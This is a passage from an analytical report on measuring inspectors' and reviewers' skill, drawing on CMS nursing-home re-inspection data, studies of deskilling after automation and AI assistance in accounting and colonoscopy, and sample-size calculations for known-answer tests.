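Federal law requires CMS to monitor at least 5 per cent of the homes each state inspects in a year. Federal inspectors can either watch a state team at work (an "observational" survey) or inspect the home again independently (a "comparative" survey). GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 4,023 observational and 976 comparative surveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. The comparative surveys are the better test, because state inspectors may work more carefully when someone is watching.

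The second visit has to come soon after the first, before the home changes. The law allows two months. CMS tightened this to between 10 and 30 working days, and in 2007 the average gap was 21. CMS also told federal teams to match the size of the state team and to include at least half of the residents whose care the state team had examined. In 2007 the two visits took almost the same number of inspector-days, 12.6 for the state teams and 12.9 for the federal teams.

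A fault that only the federal team finds may have arisen after the state team left. The federal inspectors must therefore decide whether the state team should have cited each such fault on the evidence available at the time. In one home, they found that monthly reviews of residents' medicines had been lacking since June 2006, well before the state's visit, so they decided that the state team should have cited the fault. They would have decided otherwise if the fault had concerned a resident who moved in after that visit.

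This question makes the comparison usable, but it also means the federal team rules on its own disagreement with the state. Most federal regional offices told GAO that state inspectors generally accepted the rulings. CMS added a formal process for disputing the rulings in October 2007.

### What the state teams missed

Federal teams found that state inspectors had missed at least one serious fault in 142 of the 976 homes, or about 15 per cent. The yearly figure varied between 11 and 17.5 per cent with no clear trend. State inspectors missed less serious faults much more often. In about 70 per cent of the homes, they had overlooked at least one fault that could cause more than minimal harm. At both levels, they most often missed faults in basic care, such as preventing pressure sores and making sure that residents ate and drank enough.

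State teams sometimes noticed a fault but graded it too low. GAO found 71 faults that federal teams had graded as serious and state teams had not. In their comments, federal inspectors confirmed that the state's grade was too low in 27 cases and judged it appropriate in 22. Their comments on the rest were missing or inconclusive. Adding the confirmed cases raises the overall figure by only about one percentage point.

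The 15 per cent is a share of homes rather than of faults, so it can stay the same even when inspectors become less skilled. Suppose that federal teams re-inspect 100 homes, 30 of which have one serious fault, and that the state teams caught half of these faults. The miss rate is 15 per cent. If care then improves and only 20 homes have a serious fault, but the state teams catch only a quarter of them, the miss rate is still 15 per cent even though the detection rate has halved. CMS could measure skill better by taking all the serious faults that either team found, excluding those that arose between the visits, and calculating the share that the state team caught.

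GAO also warned that the results do not show how often state inspectors miss faults in general, because CMS does not choose the homes at random. Its regional offices pick them partly for signs of trouble, such as a high rate of pressure sores or doubts about a particular state team.

Results varied widely between states. In nine states, federal teams found serious faults that state inspectors had missed in at least a quarter of the homes they re-inspected, including a third of the homes in New Mexico, South Carolina, South Dakota and Wyoming. In seven other states they found none. But some of these states had few re-inspections, and South Dakota's third was only four homes out of 12. If every state had the national rate and CMS had chosen homes at random, a state with 12 re-inspections would have four or more such homes about 8% of the time by chance. A state with ten re-inspections, such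 as Vermont, would have none about 20% of the time. Some of the nine states probably did have weaker inspectors, but it isn't possible to tell which ones from the ranking.

Re-inspection is most useful when a state starts to report fewer faults, because this could mean either better homes or weaker inspectors. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) looked at five large states where serious citations had fallen significantly. In 8 to 33 per cent of the comparative surveys there, federal teams found serious faults that state inspectors had missed. At least part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from inspectors missing faults, which no one could have suspected from the staff records discussed so far.

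Changes in method can also look like changes in skill. The share of homes with a missed lower-level fault rose from 55 per cent in 2002 to 66 per cent in 2003, the same year CMS told federal teams to look at more of the residents that state inspectors had looked at. That rule made misses easier to establish, so the jump is poor evidence that state inspectors got worse. The further rise to 74 per cent by 2007 is better evidence of a decline. GAO's *Nursing Homes*, a short update to the 2008 study, found that the rate for missed serious faults, including those graded too low, fell from 16.5 to 14.1 per cent in 2008, while the lower-level rate rose slightly to about 75 per cent.

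### Whether inexperience caused the misses

GAO then asked the inspectors and their managers why this was happening. For *Nursing Homes* (2009), 2,340 inspectors and the directors of 50 state agencies answered questionnaires. GAO left out Pennsylvania's inspectors because a senior official there had told them not to respond. The table compares the nine states with the most missed serious faults with the ten that had the fewest.

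| | All states | Ten states with fewest misses | Nine states with most misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant inspector posts | 14% | 12% | 24% |
| Inspectors with less than two years' experience | 30% | 25% | 38% |
| Inspectors who said initial training was not enough for grading faults correctly | 24% | 16% | 29% |
| Observed teams rated below satisfactory at gathering evidence | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Observed teams rated below satisfactory at deciding what to cite | 9% | 4% | 17% |

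The pattern is consistent with inexperienced inspectors missing faults, and many of the directors believed that they do. Sixteen per cent said inexperienced inspectors always or frequently contributed to missed or under-graded faults in their state, and another 48 per cent said they sometimes did. About a quarter of directors thought their inspectors' skills had declined over the previous five years. Virginia's director said nursing homes hired inspectors away once the state had trained them and they had passed CMS's qualifying test.

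This does not show that inexperience caused the misses. Agencies with many new inspectors also had more vacancies, and an inspector who is short of time can miss a fault regardless of experience. The misses also occurred between 2002 and 2007, while the staffing figures come from 2008. Reports of inexperience did not always coincide with misses, either. In six states, at least half of the inspectors said that teams always or frequently had too many newcomers who were not yet comfortable with the job. Of these, Alabama, Arizona and New Mexico were among the nine states with the most misses, but Alaska and Idaho had none. Only ten inspectors from Alaska and Idaho replied, however. GAO wrote that it "did not and could not meaningfully prioritize" among the causes.

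A stronger study would compare teams within the same state. CMS's database already held identification numbers for individual inspectors. If the states had supplied the inspectors' start dates, researchers could have checked whether teams with more new inspectors missed more problems in similar homes.

### Faults that inspectors saw and the state did not cite

Repeat inspections compare what two agencies recorded, which may differ from what their inspectors noticed. More than half of the state inspectors told GAO that supervisors at least sometimes removed faults from their reports, and about as many said that supervisors changed the grades. The supervisors may have been right to make these changes, since a citation needs evidence that will survive a challenge, and GAO could not tell whose version was more accurate. In the seven states with no missed serious faults, though, 5 per cent of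 inspectors said that supervisors always or frequently removed or changed citations, compared with 13 per cent elsewhere.

Some agencies also seem to have discouraged citations. About 20 per cent of inspectors nationally reported at least one such practice, such as letting a home correct a fault without recording it. In New Mexico, over 60 per cent said their agency had a practice of not citing certain faults. In Nebraska, more than 40 per cent reported at least one of these practices, yet the state was among those with the fewest misses. Twelve directors reported pressure from homes, the industry or legislators, and in two states officials said legislators or industry representatives had turned up during inspections.

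If an inspector records a pressure sore, a supervisor deletes the finding from the report and a federal team then finds the sore, it counts as a miss in the comparison. The agency has performed badly, but the inspector did not lack skill, and more training would not help. CMS could distinguish supervisors' deletions from inspectors' misses by comparing the federal findings with the inspectors' draft as well as the final report. Faults missing from both would point to a lack of skill or time, and faults that appear only in the draft would point to the supervisors.

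### Re-inspection in 2025 and 2026

The programme still exists, but it has become less suited to measuring skill. CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026) requires 695 monitoring visits for health standards in fiscal year 2026, at least 180 of them comparative. CMS cut the basis for calculating the total by about 10 per cent because the government shutdown of October and November 2025 kept federal inspectors from travelling. The minimum of 180 is still slightly above the average of about 163 a year that GAO studied.

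Several of the rules have loosened, however. The second visit may now take place up to 60 calendar days after the first, compared with an average gap of 31 in 2007. CMS wants 106 of the 180 second visits to follow a state's investigation of a complaint. These investigations usually concern a specific allegation, so a combined miss rate would be hard to compare with one for full inspections. In most states, CMS must make only two comparative visits a year. The federal staff who accompany state teams on the other visits no longer score them. They now give advice throughout, including on what to cite, which is probably good for training but prevents anyone from seeing what the state team would have found alone.

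Federal teams now record when a state graded a fault too low as well as when it missed one, an improvement that GAO recommended in 2008. CMS also uses the comparisons to score each state agency, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Guidance* (2026). Preliminary results for fiscal year 2026 are due in January 2027.

State agencies are still short of inspectors, and their funding has not changed since fiscal year 2015. Only 14 of them, or 27 per cent, met the standard for inspecting every home on time in fiscal year 2024, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Releases FY 2024 State Performance Standards System SPSS Findings* (2025), a notice from an association of aged-care providers. HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States' Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general, found that 25 state agencies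 reported using contractors and attributed this to staff shortages and backlogs that the pandemic made worse. The audit gives no vacancy or turnover rates to compare with GAO's from 2008.

CMS could not readily tell the auditors which inspections contractors had done. Without that record, as with the FAA's delegated work, nobody can link a change in quality to a change in who did the work. CMS has agreed to make states record whether each inspector is an employee or a contractor. If it follows through, it could compare how much each group misses.

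CMS was due to begin shorter routine inspections of higher-performing homes on 8 September 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS)* page. CMS (2026) says that this will direct states' limited resources where they are most needed. That is reasonable if the ratings are accurate. But if a home qualifies partly because past inspectors found few faults, a team that misses faults can cause the home to get a lighter inspection next time. Re-inspection might not correct the error, because CMS tells its staff to prioritize homes with signs of risk.

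### Who checks the checkers

Comparing a team's findings with a second team's works only if the second team is good. GAO's 2008 study gives some reasons for doubt. Federal inspectors who watched state teams in Wyoming and South Dakota gather evidence and decide what to cite never rated them below satisfactory. Yet federal re-inspections found that state teams had missed serious faults in a third of homes in both states. The federal office in Denver was responsible for monitoring both states. In 140 observed inspections, it rated one team below satisfactory at deciding what to cite, less than a quarter of the rate at the next most lenient office. Either the state teams worked much better when watched, or the Denver office was too easy on them. CMS told GAO that it did not plan to follow up such inconsistencies.

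GAO's comparison also counts only faults that the federal team found and the state team should have cited. It omits faults that only the state team found, which could show what the federal team missed, although the home may have corrected some of them between the visits. If federal inspectors lost skill over several years, they would find fewer of the faults that state inspectors missed, and the state agencies would appear to improve.

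Some of the firms that inspect nursing homes for the states also carry out re-inspections for CMS, which HHS OIG regards as a potential conflict of interest. OIG's auditors checked all 167 re-inspections from fiscal year 2023 for cases where the same person had made both visits, but their report does not give the result. Even when different people make the two visits, inspectors from the same firm may share training and blind spots.

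### Known-answer tests and shared software

Covert tests at airports avoid part of this problem. A tester hides a dummy weapon in a bag, takes it through a checkpoint and records whether the screeners stop it. The tester knows the weapon is there, so they do not need skill in reading X-ray images. They can also repeat the same test every year, which keeps the difficulty constant as staff change.

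Re-inspection can find neglect that no tester would have thought of. CMS also cannot plant a neglected resident in a home. It could give inspectors the records of a real case, but reading a file does not test whether they would notice an untouched meal while walking down a corridor. The two methods would work well together, because CMS could use cases with known answers to test whether federal inspectors are still fit to check the states' work.

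CMS's 2026 guidance on re-inspection does not mention AI, but software has guided inspections before. From the mid-2000s, CMS tested a method in which a program on a tablet computer led inspectors through a larger sample of residents and compared the results with national benchmarks to select areas for investigation. All eight state directors who had begun using it by late 2008 expected inspections to become more consistent, but only three expected fewer missed or under-graded faults. An independent evaluation found that inspectors cited more faults with the new method, but did not find that they had become more accurate.

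If inspectors are consistent but inaccurate, a re-inspection would give misleading results. Suppose a group of homes has 100 serious faults and an AI tool flags 84 of them. State inspectors, who are out of practice, find only a quarter of the remaining 16 and miss 12. The table shows what a federal team would report.

| | State misses the federal team finds | State misses nobody finds |
|---|---|---|
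| Federal team has kept its skill and finds three-quarters of what the tool overlooks | 9 | 3 |
| Federal team relies on the same tool and finds a quarter | 3 | 9 |

The state inspectors are equally weak in both rows, but they look three times better in the second. The example assumes that what one team misses is unrelated to what the other misses. If both teams have learned from the tool to look in the same places, the federal team would find fewer than three.

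Switching the tool off for re-inspections would help only if the federal team still practised without it the rest of the year. CMS could keep a small group that always works without the tool, even though it would be somewhat slower, and rotate its members through different states.

Known-answer tests are more reliable, provided that the answers do not come from the AI that inspectors use. If a tester asks that AI to invent realistic faults, or picks old cases that it flagged, inspectors who use it will probably do well on the test and still miss what it misses. A better source would be harm discovered in another way, for example when a hospital admitted a resident with an infected pressure sore a week after inspectors had passed the home. CMS could give the records from before the admission to inspectors who do not know the outcome, and count how many notice the sore.

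## What happened when the software was taken away

The best evidence on what people can still do without their software comes from outside government. An accounting firm in northern Europe scrapped a program and found that its accountants could no longer do the work by hand. Doctors in Poland had to work without their AI tool on some days, and on those days they found precancerous growths in fewer patients than before they had the tool.

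### An accounting firm without its program

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a firm with nearly 1,000 employees, where some accountants kept clients' records of fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. These assets lose value every year, and the accounting and tax rules in the firm's home country can give different figures for the loss. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules allow 25 per cent of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years the two sets of figures are €23,750 apart. Somebody has to record the difference, or it builds up and becomes hard to trace.

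In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did nearly all of this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method. The software calculated the figures, kept track of the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also drafted answers to questions the tax office might ask, and its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The reports contained so few errors that the tax office rarely needed to contact the firm.

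In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, said that staff "kind of didn't even know" the old program had been doing it. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the missing sums and produce correct tax reports.

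### Why nobody noticed

Nobody noticed the loss of expertise, mainly because the program worked so well. While it was running, managers saw faster work and fewer errors. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but submitted them with little checking, and one pasted the program's suggested answers into replies to the tax office. The program could show how it had arrived at its figures, but the accountants rarely used that function.

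As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But it only encouraged the others to attend outside training, and it never assessed their skills. Amy recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled everything they covered. The accountant who had kept up with the rules left soon after the firm dropped the software. The head of the unit was surprised to learn how much the others had forgotten. When she asked where some numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant replied that they came from the software's report.

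Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the process as a loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by practising, which is slow, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. If the software is reliable, they become complacent and stop attending to the task. Their skill then declines, which makes the task harder to do without the software and gives them more reason to rely on it. Managers see no reason to insist on training because the software improves the firm's results, and staff become even less attentive.

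The researchers found that attention had weakened in three respects, which they call activity awareness, competence maintenance and output assessment. Since skill itself is hard to measure, they suggest treating these as warning signs, and an agency could check for all three.

Activity awareness means knowing the steps in a task, including those the software carries out. Once a year, an agency could ask each reviewer to list from memory every step between the applicant's data and the software's conclusion, then compare the lists with the software's documentation. The exercise might take an hour. At the accounting firm, several lists would probably have omitted the depreciation differences years before any client complained.

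Competence maintenance means keeping up with the rules and methods of the field. Amy's experience shows that attendance records are poor evidence of this. When a rule changes, the agency could instead give every reviewer a short case that depends on the change and have them solve it by hand. It should record how many reviewers get it right as well as the average score.

Output assessment means checking the result before signing it. An agency's computer system could log how often reviewers correct or query drafts written by software. A falling rate could mean that reviewers were missing more errors or that the software had improved. Planting errors in a few drafts would distinguish the two, provided that a colleague removed any the reviewers missed.

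These checks are still proxies, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did not test how well the warning signs predict skill. Their evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, and only four of the employees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. Amy and another accountant joined the department at about that time, so they had never fully learned some of what the firm thought it had lost. The in-house expert's departure also made the problem worse. It is also uncertain how long the firm used the program. The 2023 article says seven years, but *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, says over a decade.

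The firm did recover. The accountants used old records to work out how the program had made its calculations, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals, and this time managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The firm was fortunate that the supplier's consultants still understood the task, and that the tax agency and the firm's clients had checked its figures. A regulator that approves an unsound safety analysis may have no such outsiders to point out the mistake.

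### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

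*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off, so the same doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

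| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |
| Afterwards, all examinations | 1,382 | 331 | 24.0% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A hospital without figures from before the tool arrived would have seen only that doctors did better with it (25.3 per cent) than without it (22.4 per cent), and might have concluded that the tool was a clear success. The earlier figure makes the benefit look doubtful, because doctors using the tool detected adenomas at no higher a rate than they had without it a few months before.

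Unlike the accounting firm's program, the tool did not hide the decline. The rate for all examinations also fell, so a manager who watched only the overall figure could have noticed.

### Objections to the Polish study

The strongest doubts concern other changes at the four centres. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Budzyń and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. This gap is serious because time pressure may explain the drop, as it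 does much of the apparent decline in rigour among senior patent examiners.

The later group of patients also included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but was slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower than before.

Osmani also questioned whether doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Margondai and colleagues report the further objection that some other results did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. Advanced adenomas were rare in both periods, so the study could easily have missed a modest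 decline. Or the doctors may have overlooked mainly small growths.

The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and doctors who start with unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway.

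In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) read the results more favourably. Doctors who can rely on a tool to spot growths may pay more attention to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed alongside the letter, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only this study.

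### A longer trial in Norway

A trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require laboratory results. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies.)

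| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Without it, they found polyps in a larger share of patients at the end than at the beginning, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Based on a rough calculation from the published counts, the change in their detection rate was between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about three. A six-point fall like the one in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

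Several differences could explain why the studies disagree. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline in detecting only those polyps. The two studies also used different AI systems.

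The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. They had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began, and the last phase came on average about a year and a half after the first, so they might have improved even without AI. The trial had no comparison group that never used the tool, so it could not show whether AI had slowed their learning.

The Polish conditions are more relevant to a regulator, because its reviewers would use AI most days and might have to do without it at short notice. If the skill returns with practice, the results of a test will depend on when it is given. Testing reviewers after a month of practice will show what they can regain, but the agency also needs to know how they would do on the day the software failed.

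### Old skills and new ones

The Polish study tested whether experienced people had lost a skill. Two sets of controlled experiments from 2026 help distinguish such a loss from a failure to learn something new.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested skills that people already had. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Half or slightly more of the participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

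| | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second of the two fractions experiments is more reliable. In the first, the researchers excluded people who had solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the assistant for help. In the second, the researchers used a short test without AI to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six. An agency could repeat the first experiment's mistake if it used reviewers' AI-assisted work to decide who was skilled enough to be tested.

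Extra skipping could explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment, but the pattern suggests that some people gave up sooner rather than forgot how to do the work. Participants who mostly asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than those who asked for hints, but they chose how to use it, so this comparison does not prove cause and effect. Because the experiments tested people immediately after a single short session, they are evidence of a quick drop in effort and performance, not of skill lost over years.

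Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well 52 software developers learned a new skill. The developers, most of whom had at least seven years' coding experience, were given two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Within the AI group, those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent, while those who left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24 and 39 per cent.

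The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise AI-written software. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in aviation, where automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. So a regulator that tested only whether its engineers could still run a calculation by hand might miss the more important loss of diagnostic skill.

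New recruits have no earlier scores, so to detect whether they are failing to learn, an agency has to compare them with previous recruits after the same length of service, or with colleagues who trained without the tool.

### How many cases a test needs

Whether a regulator could detect a decline like the one in Poland depends largely on how many cases it has. Statisticians usually plan a study so that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change (its "power"), and only a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the success rate goes from p₁ to p₂, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of cases needed in each period is approximately

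n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The last part of the formula squares the size of the change, so detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many cases.

| What the tester counts | Before | After | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
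| All patients, as in Poland | 28.4% | 22.4% | about 825 |
| Only patients who have an adenoma, if 40 per cent do | 71% | 56% | about 160 |
| Known-answer cases, small decline | 90% | 84% | about 490 |
| Known-answer cases, large decline | 90% | 70% | about 62 |

Budzyń and colleagues did not calculate a sample size, and with 795 and 648 examinations they had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size. Pedersen and colleagues did, and planned for 688 examinations per group in each phase to detect a change from 30 to 35 per cent. The formula gives about 1,376 in each phase, so their figure appears to fit the two groups of doctors combined. Each group alone would have had about an even chance of showing the change.

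A regulator has far fewer cases. Suppose it completes 40 reviews a year and its reviewers find at least one serious fault in 28.4 per cent of them. To detect a fall to 22.4 per cent, it would need more than 20 years of reviews before it adopted AI and another 20 years of unaided reviews afterwards. If it switched the AI off for only a quarter of its reviews, the second period would last more than 80 years.

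With 40 unaided reviews in each year, the regulator would have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the decline by comparing one year with the next. The difference would be statistically significant only if the rate appeared to fall by about 19 points, three times the real change. The regulator would usually find no significant difference, and the comparison would do more harm than good if managers concluded that reviewers were as good as ever.

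Testing with known-answer cases requires fewer cases, partly because every case contains something to find. Doctors can't show that they would spot an adenoma in a patient who has none, just as engineers can't show that they would catch a fault in a sound application. If 40 per cent of the Polish patients had adenomas, the fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent would mean that doctors went from finding them in 71 per cent of those patients to 56 per cent. Testing doctors only on patients with adenomas would detect the same loss of skill with about 160 cases instead of 825.

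The figure of 62 is lower still because it is based on a much larger decline. Small tests can reveal only a serious loss of skill. To detect a fall from 90 to 84 per cent, a regulator would need about 490 known-answer cases in each round, which is probably too many for most specialist offices.

An office with eight specialists could get 64 answers by giving each specialist eight short cases. If each case took half a day, the round would take 32 working days in total, which seems manageable every two or three years. It is best to test the same people in both rounds, as with the NRC's reviewers. If staff change, the office needs more answers, because those from one person tend to resemble each other. Statisticians multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. With five cases each and a ρ of 0.1, the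 62 cases become about 87, which would take 18 reviewers.

The agency could also accept more false alarms. If it tests only for a fall in skill and allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding one, 49 cases per round are enough to detect the drop from 90 to 70 per cent. A false alarm would lead to another round of testing, which is a minor burden compared with missing a real decline.

Reviewers who know they are taking a formal test will probably concentrate harder than usual, a problem the Polish study did not have. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, an exam might have missed the change. The regulator could therefore mix some of its known-answer cases into reviewers' ordinary work without identifying them. It should also record unanswered questions separately from wrong answers, since Liu and colleagues found that people may stop trying before they forget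 how to do the work.
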